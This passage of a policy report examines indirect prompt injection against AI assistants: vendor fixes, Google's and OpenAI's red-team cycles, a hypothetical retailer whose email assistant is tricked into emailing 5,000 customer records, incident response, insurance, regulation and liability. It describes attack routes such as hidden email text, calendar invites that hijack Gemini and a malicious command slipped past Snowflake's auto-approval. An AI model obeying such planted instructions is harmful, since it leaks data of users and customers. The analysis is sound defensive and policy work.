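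Products also tend to have more than one route through which data can leak. Superhuman's assistant could leak data through web search as well as through images, and the web search route did not need Google's domain. Rovo also displays outside images, though PromptArmor did not build a full attack using them. Vendors can also start by blocking the route through which malicious instructions enter. When Oasis Security reported three chained flaws in Claude's chat service, Anthropic first fixed the one that let hidden instructions into the chat box and was still working on the others when Oasis published its report (Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*).

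Closing the routes by which data can leave is still useful, because a fooled model that cannot send data out cannot leak it, and a fixed rule works however the next payload is worded. But closing them one at a time leaves others open. PromptArmor advised Notion to block all outside images in the AI's output unless the user approves them. That single rule would cover Google Forms, cloud storage and whatever attackers use next.

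### Testing between reports

Google and OpenAI also look for attacks themselves instead of waiting for the next report. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the process for Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products:

1. Google collects attacks from its own testers, from automated attacking software, from its reward programme and from publications by outsiders.
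2. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new and assign it to a team.
3. Software generates variants of the attack, so that the defence does not simply learn one wording.
4. If the threat is urgent, Google changes a fixed rule, for example to block a pattern of text or a sequence of tool calls. Retraining the filters and the Gemini model takes longer.
5. Google runs the simulated attacks with and without the new defence to measure the difference.

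The third and fifth steps address the weakness of one-off repairs, at least for variants the software can generate. Gavish writes that the success rate of attacks has fallen but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the process works. He also writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

OpenAI runs a similar cycle for Atlas, its browser. An automated attacker, trained by trial and error, searches for injections that work on the browser's agent. When it finds a new kind, OpenAI retrains the agent against it and adjusts the surrounding safeguards, ideally before outsiders discover the same attack. The company described this process in December 2025 and wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

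Both companies have therefore accepted that they will always have to work to stay ahead of attackers. They have advantages over a lone researcher, since they can see inside their models and attempt far more attacks. But Codex had its Google Forms leak four months after OpenAI described the process for Atlas, which suggests that even a single company is slow to apply lessons from one product to another.

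### Who carries the remaining risk

Rehberger accuses vendors of releasing agents they know to be unsafe and using a warning to protect themselves. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode gives the accusation some support. The setting, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, uses fixed rules to restrict the network requests that could carry data out of ChatGPT. It doesn't stop a payload from distorting an answer. Willison approves of the design but points out that it implies ChatGPT lacks robust protection against a determined attacker without the setting.

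OpenAI leaves Lockdown Mode off by default. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, said it was "not meant for everyone" and suits people whose identity, work or data puts them at enough risk to justify losing some features. This division is reasonable if users know which group they are in. Someone who connects a mailbox full of medical letters may not think of themselves as a target, but an attacker who sends a payload to a million addresses can reach them without singling them out.

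Vendors also rely on warnings. After Rehberger's report on data theft, Anthropic urged users to monitor Claude or disable its access, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. Monitoring would have helped little with Rovo, because an employee who reopened the chat saw the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

Vendors say they manage the risk through permissions, gradual release and published tests. Permissions are the weakest of these, because people approve nearly everything and the automatic approval rules have gaps. For example, Snowflake's coding agent treated a common command for displaying files as safe to run without approval, and PromptArmor hid a malicious command inside it. Snowflake has fixed the flaw.

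Gradual release could in principle limit how many people a new flaw affects. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a "research preview" for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. The upload attack was public by 14 January, and on 16 January Anthropic opened the product to subscribers paying $20 a month. Four days left little time to learn from the first stage, and the disclosure of the attack did not visibly delay the next one.

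Publishing test results is a better answer. When Anthropic made the default in Claude Code safer by switching it to auto mode, it published both the failures and the successes from its tests. Yet when Rehberger later got his code to run under auto mode, Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

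The charge therefore fits some vendors and products much better than others. It is strongest where a fixed rule would stop the theft but the vendor leaves it switched off, or where a setting does less than its name suggests, as with Atlassian's Rovo. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default for its paying business plans and lets administrators disable web search, but PromptArmor found that Rovo's tool for opening web addresses remained available even then. An administrator who had disabled web search to keep data inside the company would have had no way of knowing that data could still leave through that tool.

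## How organisations that use AI prepare for and respond to it

A company that uses an AI assistant can't retrain the model, and its administrators may not know every way data can leave. But the company decides what the assistant can access, what it logs and who can switch it off, and those choices matter most during an incident.

### A theft of 5,000 customer records

Suppose an online retailer has an AI assistant that reads the customer-service inbox, looks up orders in the customer database and sends replies. A message arrives with hidden instructions to email a customer list to an outside address for an audit. The assistant exports the names, addresses and order histories of 5,000 customers and sends them to that address.

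The retailer's security software has little to detect, because no malware ran and nobody logged in with a stolen password. The assistant used permissions the retailer had given it. An ordinary rule on outgoing mail could still have caught the theft, for example by holding any message with more than 50 customer records attached. Without such a rule, the retailer may not learn of the theft until the thief contacts it.

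*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that no standard security control would have helped in 329 of them. Her sample includes harms that involve no theft, such as biased decisions, so standard controls would probably help in a larger share of data theft incidents.

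Once the retailer knows about the attack, it has to stop the assistant without destroying the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), published through the standards body OASIS, recommends disabling an agent's tools. For assistants with a memory, it also suggests wiping the memory and conversation history. Because this would erase both any instruction the attacker had saved there and the record of it, the framework advises making copies first. The retailer should therefore first stop the assistant from sending anything out, which stops the loss and leaves time to copy the rest.

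Resetting employees' passwords, a normal response to data theft, may achieve nothing here because the assistant probably has its own access tokens for the mailbox and the database, and these can keep working after a password change. The retailer has to revoke each token and check that it no longer works. Cline skipped that check, and someone later used the credential it had meant to delete. The retailer should also replace any password or key in text the assistant read, in case the assistant sent that out too.

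The retailer should preserve the full inputs and tool calls, which it needs to trace any injection. It should also preserve the assistant's raw output because, according to the framework, a model generally won't produce the same output twice. Some of these records may exist only on the vendor's servers, and the vendor may delete them after a few weeks, so the retailer should ask for them on the first day.

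To find the planted text, investigators can start from the email that carried the records and work back through everything the model read in that session. They should then search every other mailbox for the same wording and the same outside address, since the attacker may have written to more than one. They can leave the harder task of proving that the text caused the theft until later, but they should remove the message from the inbox right away, because the assistant might read the message again as soon as someone switches the assistant back on.

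The last task is to work out what the thief got. Suppose the database holds 200,000 customer records, and the assistant retrieved 8,000 and attached 5,000 of them to an email. If the retailer has the sent email and has ruled out other routes out, such as web requests, it can conclude that the thief got 5,000. If its logs show what the assistant retrieved but not what it sent, the retailer can't rule out that the thief got all 8,000. If it has no log of database queries, it may have to treat all 200,000 customers as victims, and the legal time limits for reporting the theft may already have started.

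Most of this is ordinary incident response, such as putting one person in charge, cutting off access, copying evidence and counting the affected records. The ordinary approach fails mainly in detection, because there is no malware or strange login to raise an alarm, and in recovery. After a ransomware attack, a company restores a clean backup and fixes the hole the attacker used, but restoring a clean copy of the retailer's assistant would leave it as easy to fool as before.

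Recovery therefore has to include changing what the assistant can do. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the retailer's assistant could have looked up only the customer's own orders while reading that customer's email, so it could not have exported 5,000 records, whatever instructions the hidden text contained.

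### What the published guidance adds

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is most useful on preparation. It lists what to log, including the documents an assistant retrieved and the tools it called, and recommends quarterly exercises. It includes a playbook for prompt injection, but the playbook would have worked badly for the theft at the retailer.

The first step in that playbook is to scan text for known attack wording. David C warns against this kind of filter because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. If the scan finds a payload in a retrieved document, responders filter or remove the document, alert the security team and log the incident. They disable the agent only when the payload is in the agent's own configuration, and the playbook has no step for checking whether the agent has already followed the injected instructions. This response is reasonable if the company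 caught the attempt in time, but the framework's general advice on containment is much better for a successful theft.

Microsoft (2026) published a five-step playbook built around its own security products. In its example, a finance analyst asks an AI tool to summarise a news article, and hidden text at the end of the link makes the summary highly negative. The attacker steals nothing, so the example offers little help with revoking access or counting exposed records. But the analyst's employer had never approved the tool, and Microsoft's first step is to find out which AI tools employees are using. A company needs to know this before it can preserve the tools' logs.

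Other guidance deals with recognising an incident. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises on AI tools connected to email and file storage, and warns that the trigger and the evidence may differ from those in a normal cyber incident. OWASP's guide (2025) uses EchoLeak as an example and gives criteria for telling AI incidents from ordinary ones. OWASP also acknowledges that no definition of an AI incident is widely accepted, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes that passage to its clients. Recognition matters because an employee who notices an AI assistant behaving oddly may not realise that the company's incident plan applies.

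According to *When the Playbook Breaks*, by Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte in Italy, most security teams have mature playbooks for ransomware and email fraud, but very few have one for an AI assistant that an attacker has hijacked. This is their professional judgement, not a survey result.

### Policy and practice

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers. Its reasons included indirect injection, agents' own mistakes, stolen logins and the risk that employees might have the browser complete their security training for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. Gartner recommended the block "for Now" in the report's title and "in the foreseeable future" in its text, as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*.

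In tests since then, some browser agents have resisted attacks far better than others, which supports a more selective policy. A ban on browsers also does not protect other assistants that read text from strangers, so the retailer could have followed Gartner's advice fully and still lost its records.

A ban also does not guarantee that people stop using a tool. Two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools that their employer has banned, according to *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026). That figure covers AI tools in general, but an employee who hides a chatbot might also hide an AI browser, leaving the company without control over it or logs from it.

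Approval rules have the same weakness. A company can truthfully report that a person must approve each of an agent's actions even if its staff approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's users do. A survey of what companies require would not reveal how often staff approve actions.

The surveys themselves come mostly from companies with something to sell:

| Survey | Finding | Sponsor's interest | What it leaves open |
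|---|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks, 225 organisations | 41–44% lack basic controls such as human oversight; 55–63% lack limits on an agent's purpose, a kill switch or network isolation | Sells data controls | How well the controls work where they exist |
| BlackFog, security leaders | 47% report sensitive data exposed through AI tools | Sells protection against data theft | Whether an attacker was involved |

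The Kiteworks figures appear in Freestone (2026), *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, an article by the company's chief strategy officer. If the higher range applies to each of the three controls separately, more than half of the organisations had no quick way to switch off an agent and could not have taken the retailer's first step. With 225 respondents, chance alone could shift such a figure by six or seven percentage points, but who chose to respond probably affects it more.

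BlackFog's *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (2026) is weaker evidence about injection, because its wording would also cover an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. IBM's finding about missing access controls supports Kiteworks' general point, but only for organisations that had already suffered an AI-related breach.

None of these figures covers testing before purchase, when a company has the most bargaining power. A buyer can ask whether it will be able to export complete logs, disable a single tool without shutting down the whole assistant, and be told about new tools before they go live. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that contracts define who does what in an incident. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

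A buyer can also fill a trial account with invented customers and send it harmless payloads. A few refusals are weak evidence of safety, since a payload that usually fails can still work on a later attempt. The buyer learns more by assuming the model will follow the injected instructions and checking whether anything else stops the data from leaving.

### Whether insurance would pay

The retailer would have to pay for investigators, lawyers and letters to 5,000 customers. Cyber insurance normally covers costs like these, but most policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An outsider planned the theft from the retailer, but the assistant had permission to open the database, so an insurer could dispute whether the access was unauthorised.

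Organisations would probably still claim for losses from indirect prompt injection under their cyber insurance. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. They expect cyber policies to remain the main cover for injection, because cyber insurers have adapted to new methods of attack before, including ransomware, and because data theft fits the usual policy wording even when an AI model was involved.

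The clearest public statement comes from the insurer Coalition (no relation to the Coalition for Secure AI). In March 2024 it expanded its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI (Coalition, 2024). A table in Coalition's *How AI risk is covered* now includes an attacker using prompt injection against an AI tool to steal customer data, and lists the loss under breach response costs. This example is nearly identical to the retailer's case, although the page states that it doesn't guarantee coverage.

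Other insurers have taken very different positions, as Leung and colleagues and Claims Journal report:

| Company | Published position | Likely effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| QBE | If an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy covers it | Probably covered, if QBE accepts the theft as conventional |
| AIUC | Sells liability cover for AI agents of up to $50 million, including for data leaks | Could help if customers sue |
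| Armilla | Sells liability cover of up to $25 million for model errors and agent failures | Depends on whether obeying a payload counts as a failure |
| W. R. Berkley | Has filed a broad AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals | Could block a claim against the retailer's directors |
| Verisk | Offers US insurers standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies | Little, if the retailer has separate cyber cover |

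Verisk's wording has spread quickly. Hinton reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, though Kenneally cautions that an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it. The records also concern general liability, so they are weak evidence that companies are losing cover for data theft.

Reports conflict on how insurers are changing cyber policies. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that insurers have begun adding AI exclusions and lower limits. The law firm Fenwick warns that revised definitions may be shrinking cover in ways a customer could easily miss. Claims Journal interviewed analysts and eight executives and found that insurers were mostly clarifying their wording instead of adding exclusions.

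All three could be right, since each insurer writes its own terms. The analytics firm CyberCube built a grid that sets six kinds of AI event against eleven types of policy, but left every square blank for insurers to fill in (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*). AXA XL, an insurer that sells AI cover, named four likely kinds of loss, including an AI-related data breach, but also did not say which policy would pay for each (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*).

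Even with suitable policy wording, the retailer would need evidence to support its claim. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that a company should be able to show what its AI system could do, what it actually did and how the loss fits the policy. Under their scheme, a fixed limit on exports would count as evidence, but an instruction never to email customer lists would count for little, because the assistant could still email them. The scheme is not an industry standard, but the retailer's investigators would need most of the records it calls for anyway.

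No insurance claim for a loss caused by prompt injection appears to be public. Leung and colleagues found no published claims data for any of the specialist AI insurance products, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, it took a decade of claims to settle what the first cyber policies meant.

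Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Claims Journal that some in the insurance industry are considering how to exclude events in which a single AI model contributes to losses at many organisations at once. This could matter a great deal for injection, because a payload that worked on a popular email assistant could cause such an event. The retailer might be covered if it were the only victim, but not if the same email had also worked on a thousand other companies' assistants.

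## What governments and standards bodies require

Several governments now warn about indirect prompt injection by name in advice and voluntary standards, but the laws that bind companies cover it only through general wording about cybersecurity and stolen data. Those laws can still impose tight deadlines. For example, an EU company has three days to report a loss of customer data, however the thief got the data.

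### What the security agencies advise

David C's recommendations for the UK's NCSC include deterministic safeguards and reduced privileges. They start from the premise that some risk remains after a company has taken every sensible precaution. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security can't tolerate this residual risk. He also suggests logging the model's full input and output, which would preserve much of the evidence an investigator needs.

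On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six security agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), describes malicious prompts in phishing emails that make an agent download malware, and warns that web search can expose an agent to indirect prompt injection.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The online retailer whose email assistant leaked 5,000 customer records would have violated both recommendations. So would many ordinary users of AI assistants, since a mailbox almost always contains sensitive material. Companies buy these products largely because they can work with private data, so many will probably ignore the advice about sensitive tasks.

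In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives an agent that approves purchases access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the agent did everything under its own trusted identity. The agencies call this a confused deputy. An investigator would face the same problem of misleading logs after a prompt injection.

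To limit such damage, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for separate functions, human approval for high-stakes actions, and tested procedures for containing a compromised agent. They also recommend filters for prompt injection. This advice is in some tension with David C's warning about filters that block known phrases, but the agencies want filters that analyse meaning as well, and they tell companies not to rely on any single control.

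In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the warning about prompt injection while encouraging organisations to keep adopting AI.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and it is some of the most specific guidance in Asia. It treats prompt injection as one of the risks that agents inherit from language models. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment and to make named people responsible for what the agent does. The framework is voluntary, but a company that follows it remains legally responsible for its agents.

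### A standard that barely mentions injection

The European standards body ETSI has turned similar advice into a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 to replace TS 104 223, the April 2025 technical specification to which David C had matched his recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the new standard. The UK plans to update its own code of practice to match, according to Wired-Gov.

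Wired-Gov lists indirect prompt injection among the high-risk threats that the standard addresses. But the standard uses the term only in its introduction, not in its numbered provisions. The provision on analysing threats gives other examples, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. A company could work through every provision without being led to consider the text its assistant reads.

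Several provisions would nevertheless have helped the retailer. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Provision | Strength | Effect on the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Give an AI system only the permissions it needs, and assess their risk | Shall | The assistant might not have been able to export 5,000 records |
| Tell operators, and through them users, about threats that the developer can't resolve | Shall | The vendor would have had to warn the retailer about injection |
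| Create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery | Shall | Staff would have known how to stop the assistant |
| Log what the system and its users do | Shall | The retailer could probably have counted the stolen records |
| Analyse the logs for security breaches and odd behaviour | Should | The retailer might have noticed the theft before the thief made contact |
| Use independent security testers | Should | A tester might have found the weakness first |

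A company could therefore meet the logging requirement with records that nobody reads. The wording also doesn't clearly require the company to keep the text the model received, and without that text an investigator can't show that an injection took place.

Under the provision on human oversight, a company that relies on people to control a risk must verify the technical measures that support those people. People approve nearly every request, so a company that relied on an approval button would struggle to show that the button reduced the risk.

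These requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or agree to it in a contract. Under EU law, a product that follows certain officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the relevant law. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to be one of those standards, since its entry in Estonia's national catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

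### The American consultation

The US standards institute, NIST, calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take harmful actions. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run experiments on how to measure the risk, and NIST describes many current agents as vulnerable.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. NIST cited indirect prompt injection as an example risk in its announcement. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed the more than 80 substantive replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. They found that respondents generally considered indirect injection the greatest threat and did not trust models to resist it on their own. Perplexity, CrowdStrike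 and others called for at least one deterministic safeguard outside the model.

Respondents agreed much less on what should follow. They most often asked NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents, and trade associations wanted any guidance to remain voluntary. Many respondents also had products to promote. Okta, which sells identity software, wanted each agent to have its own digital identity, and GoDaddy, which sells web domains, proposed a naming system for agents based on domains. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the company whose design NIST adopts could gain a lasting advantage over competitors.

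Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the definitions in US federal security law and NIST's incident guidance suit an intruder who enters a system without permission, but don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm by misusing access its owner gave it. This affects incident counts, because an agency that applied the definitions strictly might not record such harm as a security incident. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network separately proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on the CVE catalogue.

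The consultation produced a report on the responses but no requirements. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents pose new threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. Respondents wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

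A voluntary standard can still gain legal force indirectly. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's eventual guidance as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. A company that ignored the guidance would not be breaking any rule, but could find it harder to win a lawsuit or buy insurance.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main cybersecurity duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that screen job applicants, which a hidden line in a CV could manipulate.

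Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter its "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the text published by Holistic AI, a company that sells compliance services. Indirect injection fits that description well, although neither the article nor the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions it by name. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against specific attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

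The list comes from an earlier period of AI research, when the typical attack was an image subtly altered to make a model misidentify it. A hidden instruction in a CV is arguably such an input, but the general duty is a firmer basis for a claim. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in Article 15 and its equivalent for general-purpose models, and argues that the Act's terms need to match those of machine-learning research more closely.

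In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment tools and other systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

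Article 73 of the Act requires the provider, usually the vendor, to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of passport scans from a recruiter's system might qualify as such a breach.

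The July amendment did not postpone this article, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that define them. The article therefore seems likely to lead to few, if any, reports before December 2027.

Once it does apply, one provision could help with injections in particular. During its investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. A hasty change could make it impossible to rerun the session and confirm the injection.

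The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September, eight weeks late (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft also refers to Article 55, which since August 2025 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. One retailer's loss of 5,000 customer records would probably be too small to count.

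### Who would have to report the stolen records

If the retailer is based in the EU, Article 73 would not apply even after 2027, because its customer-service assistant is not on the high-risk list. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would almost certainly apply. It covers any security breach that leads to the unauthorised disclosure of personal data, although it doesn't mention AI or prompt injection. The disclosure would be unauthorised even though the assistant had permission to open the database, because nobody authorised it to send the records to a thief.

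The retailer has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority after becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the thief makes contact at noon on Tuesday, and staff quickly find the outgoing email with the records attached, the report is due by noon on Friday, even if they haven't found the hidden instructions. The report must cover the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and the retailer's response, but the retailer can supply missing details later.

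The retailer must also tell the customers without undue delay if the theft puts them at high risk. A list of people who bought HIV tests would meet that threshold, though a list of garden tool buyers might not. If the vendor handles the emails on the retailer's behalf, it must alert only the retailer once it learns of the breach, and the retailer then reports to the authority.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only for high-risk breaches. Under the proposal, the seller of garden tools might not have to report the theft to anyone.

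Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

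The Act applies to products such as an installable email program, along with any online service the program needs to work. It generally doesn't apply to an assistant that exists only as a website. It is unclear whether a model's general tendency to obey planted text counts as a vulnerability, although a specific flaw, such as a route for data to escape, should qualify. The tampered release of Cline might have triggered a report, but it came seven months before the reporting duty began.

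American law would require much less. State breach laws usually require notice only when a name is stolen together with something like a social security number, a bank login or medical information. Names, addresses and ordinary purchases would not be enough in most states, so an American retailer might have no duty to tell its customers. A company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to a reasonable investor). Losing 5,000 records would rarely be material to a company of that size.

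The newest state AI laws target disasters much larger than ordinary data theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Does the theft count? |
|---|---|---|---|
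| GDPR | Retailer, to the data protection authority and sometimes customers | 72 hours for the authority | Almost certainly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of the assistant, to a national response team and ENISA | 24 hours for the first warning | Only if the assistant is part of a covered product |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market authority | Usually 15 days | No |
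| US securities rules | Listed company, to investors | Four business days after finding the incident material | Probably not |
| US state breach laws | Retailer, to customers and sometimes the state | Varies; 30 days for customers in California | Probably not |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's emergency office | Usually 15 days | No |
| Singapore's data protection law | Retailer, to the data protection commission | Three days after finding that the breach is notifiable | Yes, because it affects at least 500 people |

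The same theft would therefore have to be reported in Ireland and Singapore, but quite possibly not in Texas. Breach statistics would differ between countries even if attackers were equally successful in each.

### What nobody would have to report

If the retailer's mail system had held the message because it contained more than 50 customer records, there would have been no unauthorised disclosure and probably nothing to report under the GDPR. But an injection can also cause a reportable breach without sending data out. If it made the assistant change customers' delivery addresses, that would be an unlawful alteration of personal data. The attack on Copilot for Word that halves the numbers in a financial report would usually involve no personal data, so the GDPR would not apply.

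Demonstrations are mostly exempt from mandatory reporting too. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, and its preamble excludes flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing. A test like Varonis's attack on Rovo would not trigger a report. Manufacturers may report such flaws and near misses voluntarily. The main exception would be a researcher who reached real customers' data without permission, because the GDPR covers unauthorised access whatever the motive.

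Even a reported theft may not be recorded as an injection. A retailer could accurately tell its data protection authority that an automated system had emailed customer data to the wrong person. The authority would learn that injection was the cause only if the retailer had identified and reported it. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act are more likely to reveal the cause, since the manufacturer must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack. But these reports are not public, so outsiders would depend on ENISA or national authorities to publish totals by cause.

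### Who is liable

The thief is liable, but victims can rarely find or sue one. The most obvious party for the customers to sue is the retailer, which chose to connect the assistant to their data.

A company could not escape liability simply by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was small and involved no attacker, so it doesn't settle who is liable after an injection, but other courts are unlikely to find the airline's argument more persuasive.

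The retailer has a better defence under the GDPR. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its precautions were appropriate. The retailer would therefore need records of what its assistant could do and why. The court also accepted that victims can claim compensation for fear of misuse of their data, so 5,000 customers might each have a small claim.

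The retailer could then try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the result would depend heavily on their contract, which may cap what the vendor owes. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for another is liable if it acts outside its client's lawful instructions. The retailer could argue that emailing a customer list to a stranger went beyond its instruction to answer customers. The vendor could reply that the retailer gave the assistant unnecessary access despite a clear warning. The ETSI standard's requirement to disclose unresolved threats could therefore protect vendors as well as customers, because a retailer that had received the warning would struggle to claim that it didn't know about the risk.

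The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, would help little with indirect prompt injection, because only individuals can claim and a data leak is not in itself a type of damage the rules cover. The rules do treat software as a product, and a maker can't reduce its liability by pointing to an attacker who exploited a defect. A person whose agent deleted irreplaceable family photos on a stranger's instruction would therefore have a stronger case than one whose data was only leaked.

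No website carried the payload in the retailer's case. If it had been in a product review on another company's site, EU law would generally have protected that company unless it knew about the illegal content and failed to remove it promptly. US law protects hosts even more broadly for what their users post. A host can credibly say it didn't know about text that is invisible on the page. A company that writes the hidden instructions itself couldn't use this defence, so it wouldn't have protected Alibaba Cloud if the text that its servers sent to a customer's agent had caused harm.

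Regulators could also fine the retailer for poor security, and an older case indicates how they might reason. In 2016 the UK's privacy regulator fined the telecoms company TalkTalk £400,000 after an attacker used SQL injection to reach the personal data of nearly 157,000 customers. The regulator stressed that this kind of attack was well understood and that defences existed. It could not say the same about prompt injection, so it would have to ask whether a company had limited the damage a model following injected instructions could do.

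Whether a retailer was at fault could depend on which official text the regulator or court applied. The retailer would have a reasonable defence under ETSI's standard if it had given its assistant only the access it needed, assessed the risk and kept logs. But the six agencies advise keeping agents away from sensitive tasks, and by that advice the same retailer would have been at fault from the day it connected the assistant to its customer database.

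## Whether incidents have changed security practice and policy

Vendors have tightened many AI products since 2025, and Australia is preparing a dedicated law on AI safety. Some of these changes followed security incidents, but that alone doesn't prove that the incidents caused them. An incident deserves the credit for a change if it meets three conditions:

1. The change came after the decision-maker learned of the incident.
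2. The decision-maker cited the incident as a reason.
3. No other cause explains the change as well.

Cline removed the agent that sorted its bug reports on 9 February 2026, eight days before someone published the tampered release, so the attack on its users can't have caused the removal. Adnan Khan's public write-up almost certainly did, since Cline acted within 30 minutes of its publication after ignoring his private reports for more than five weeks.

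The second condition is less reliable. A politician may cite a scandal to promote a law that officials were already drafting, and a company may follow legal advice not to name a flaw. The third condition helps with the first problem, but some incidents will still look less influential than they were because companies stayed silent.

### Product changes after demonstrations

Google has given explicit credit to a 2025 demonstration by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, which showed that instructions in a Google Calendar invitation could hijack Gemini, the company's AI assistant. The hijacked assistant could delete the victim's appointments, send out their emails, reveal their location, and open the windows or turn on the boiler in a connected home.

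The researchers began working with Google on the problem in February, and Google announced changes in June. According to aggregoctt's *Researchers design “promptware” attack with Google Calendar to turn Gemini evil*, Google's Andy Wen told Wired that studying the attack had "directly accelerated" new defences against prompt injection. The demonstration therefore meets the first two conditions, even though it had no victims. But "accelerated" implies that Google was already building the defences, so the demonstration may explain only their timing.

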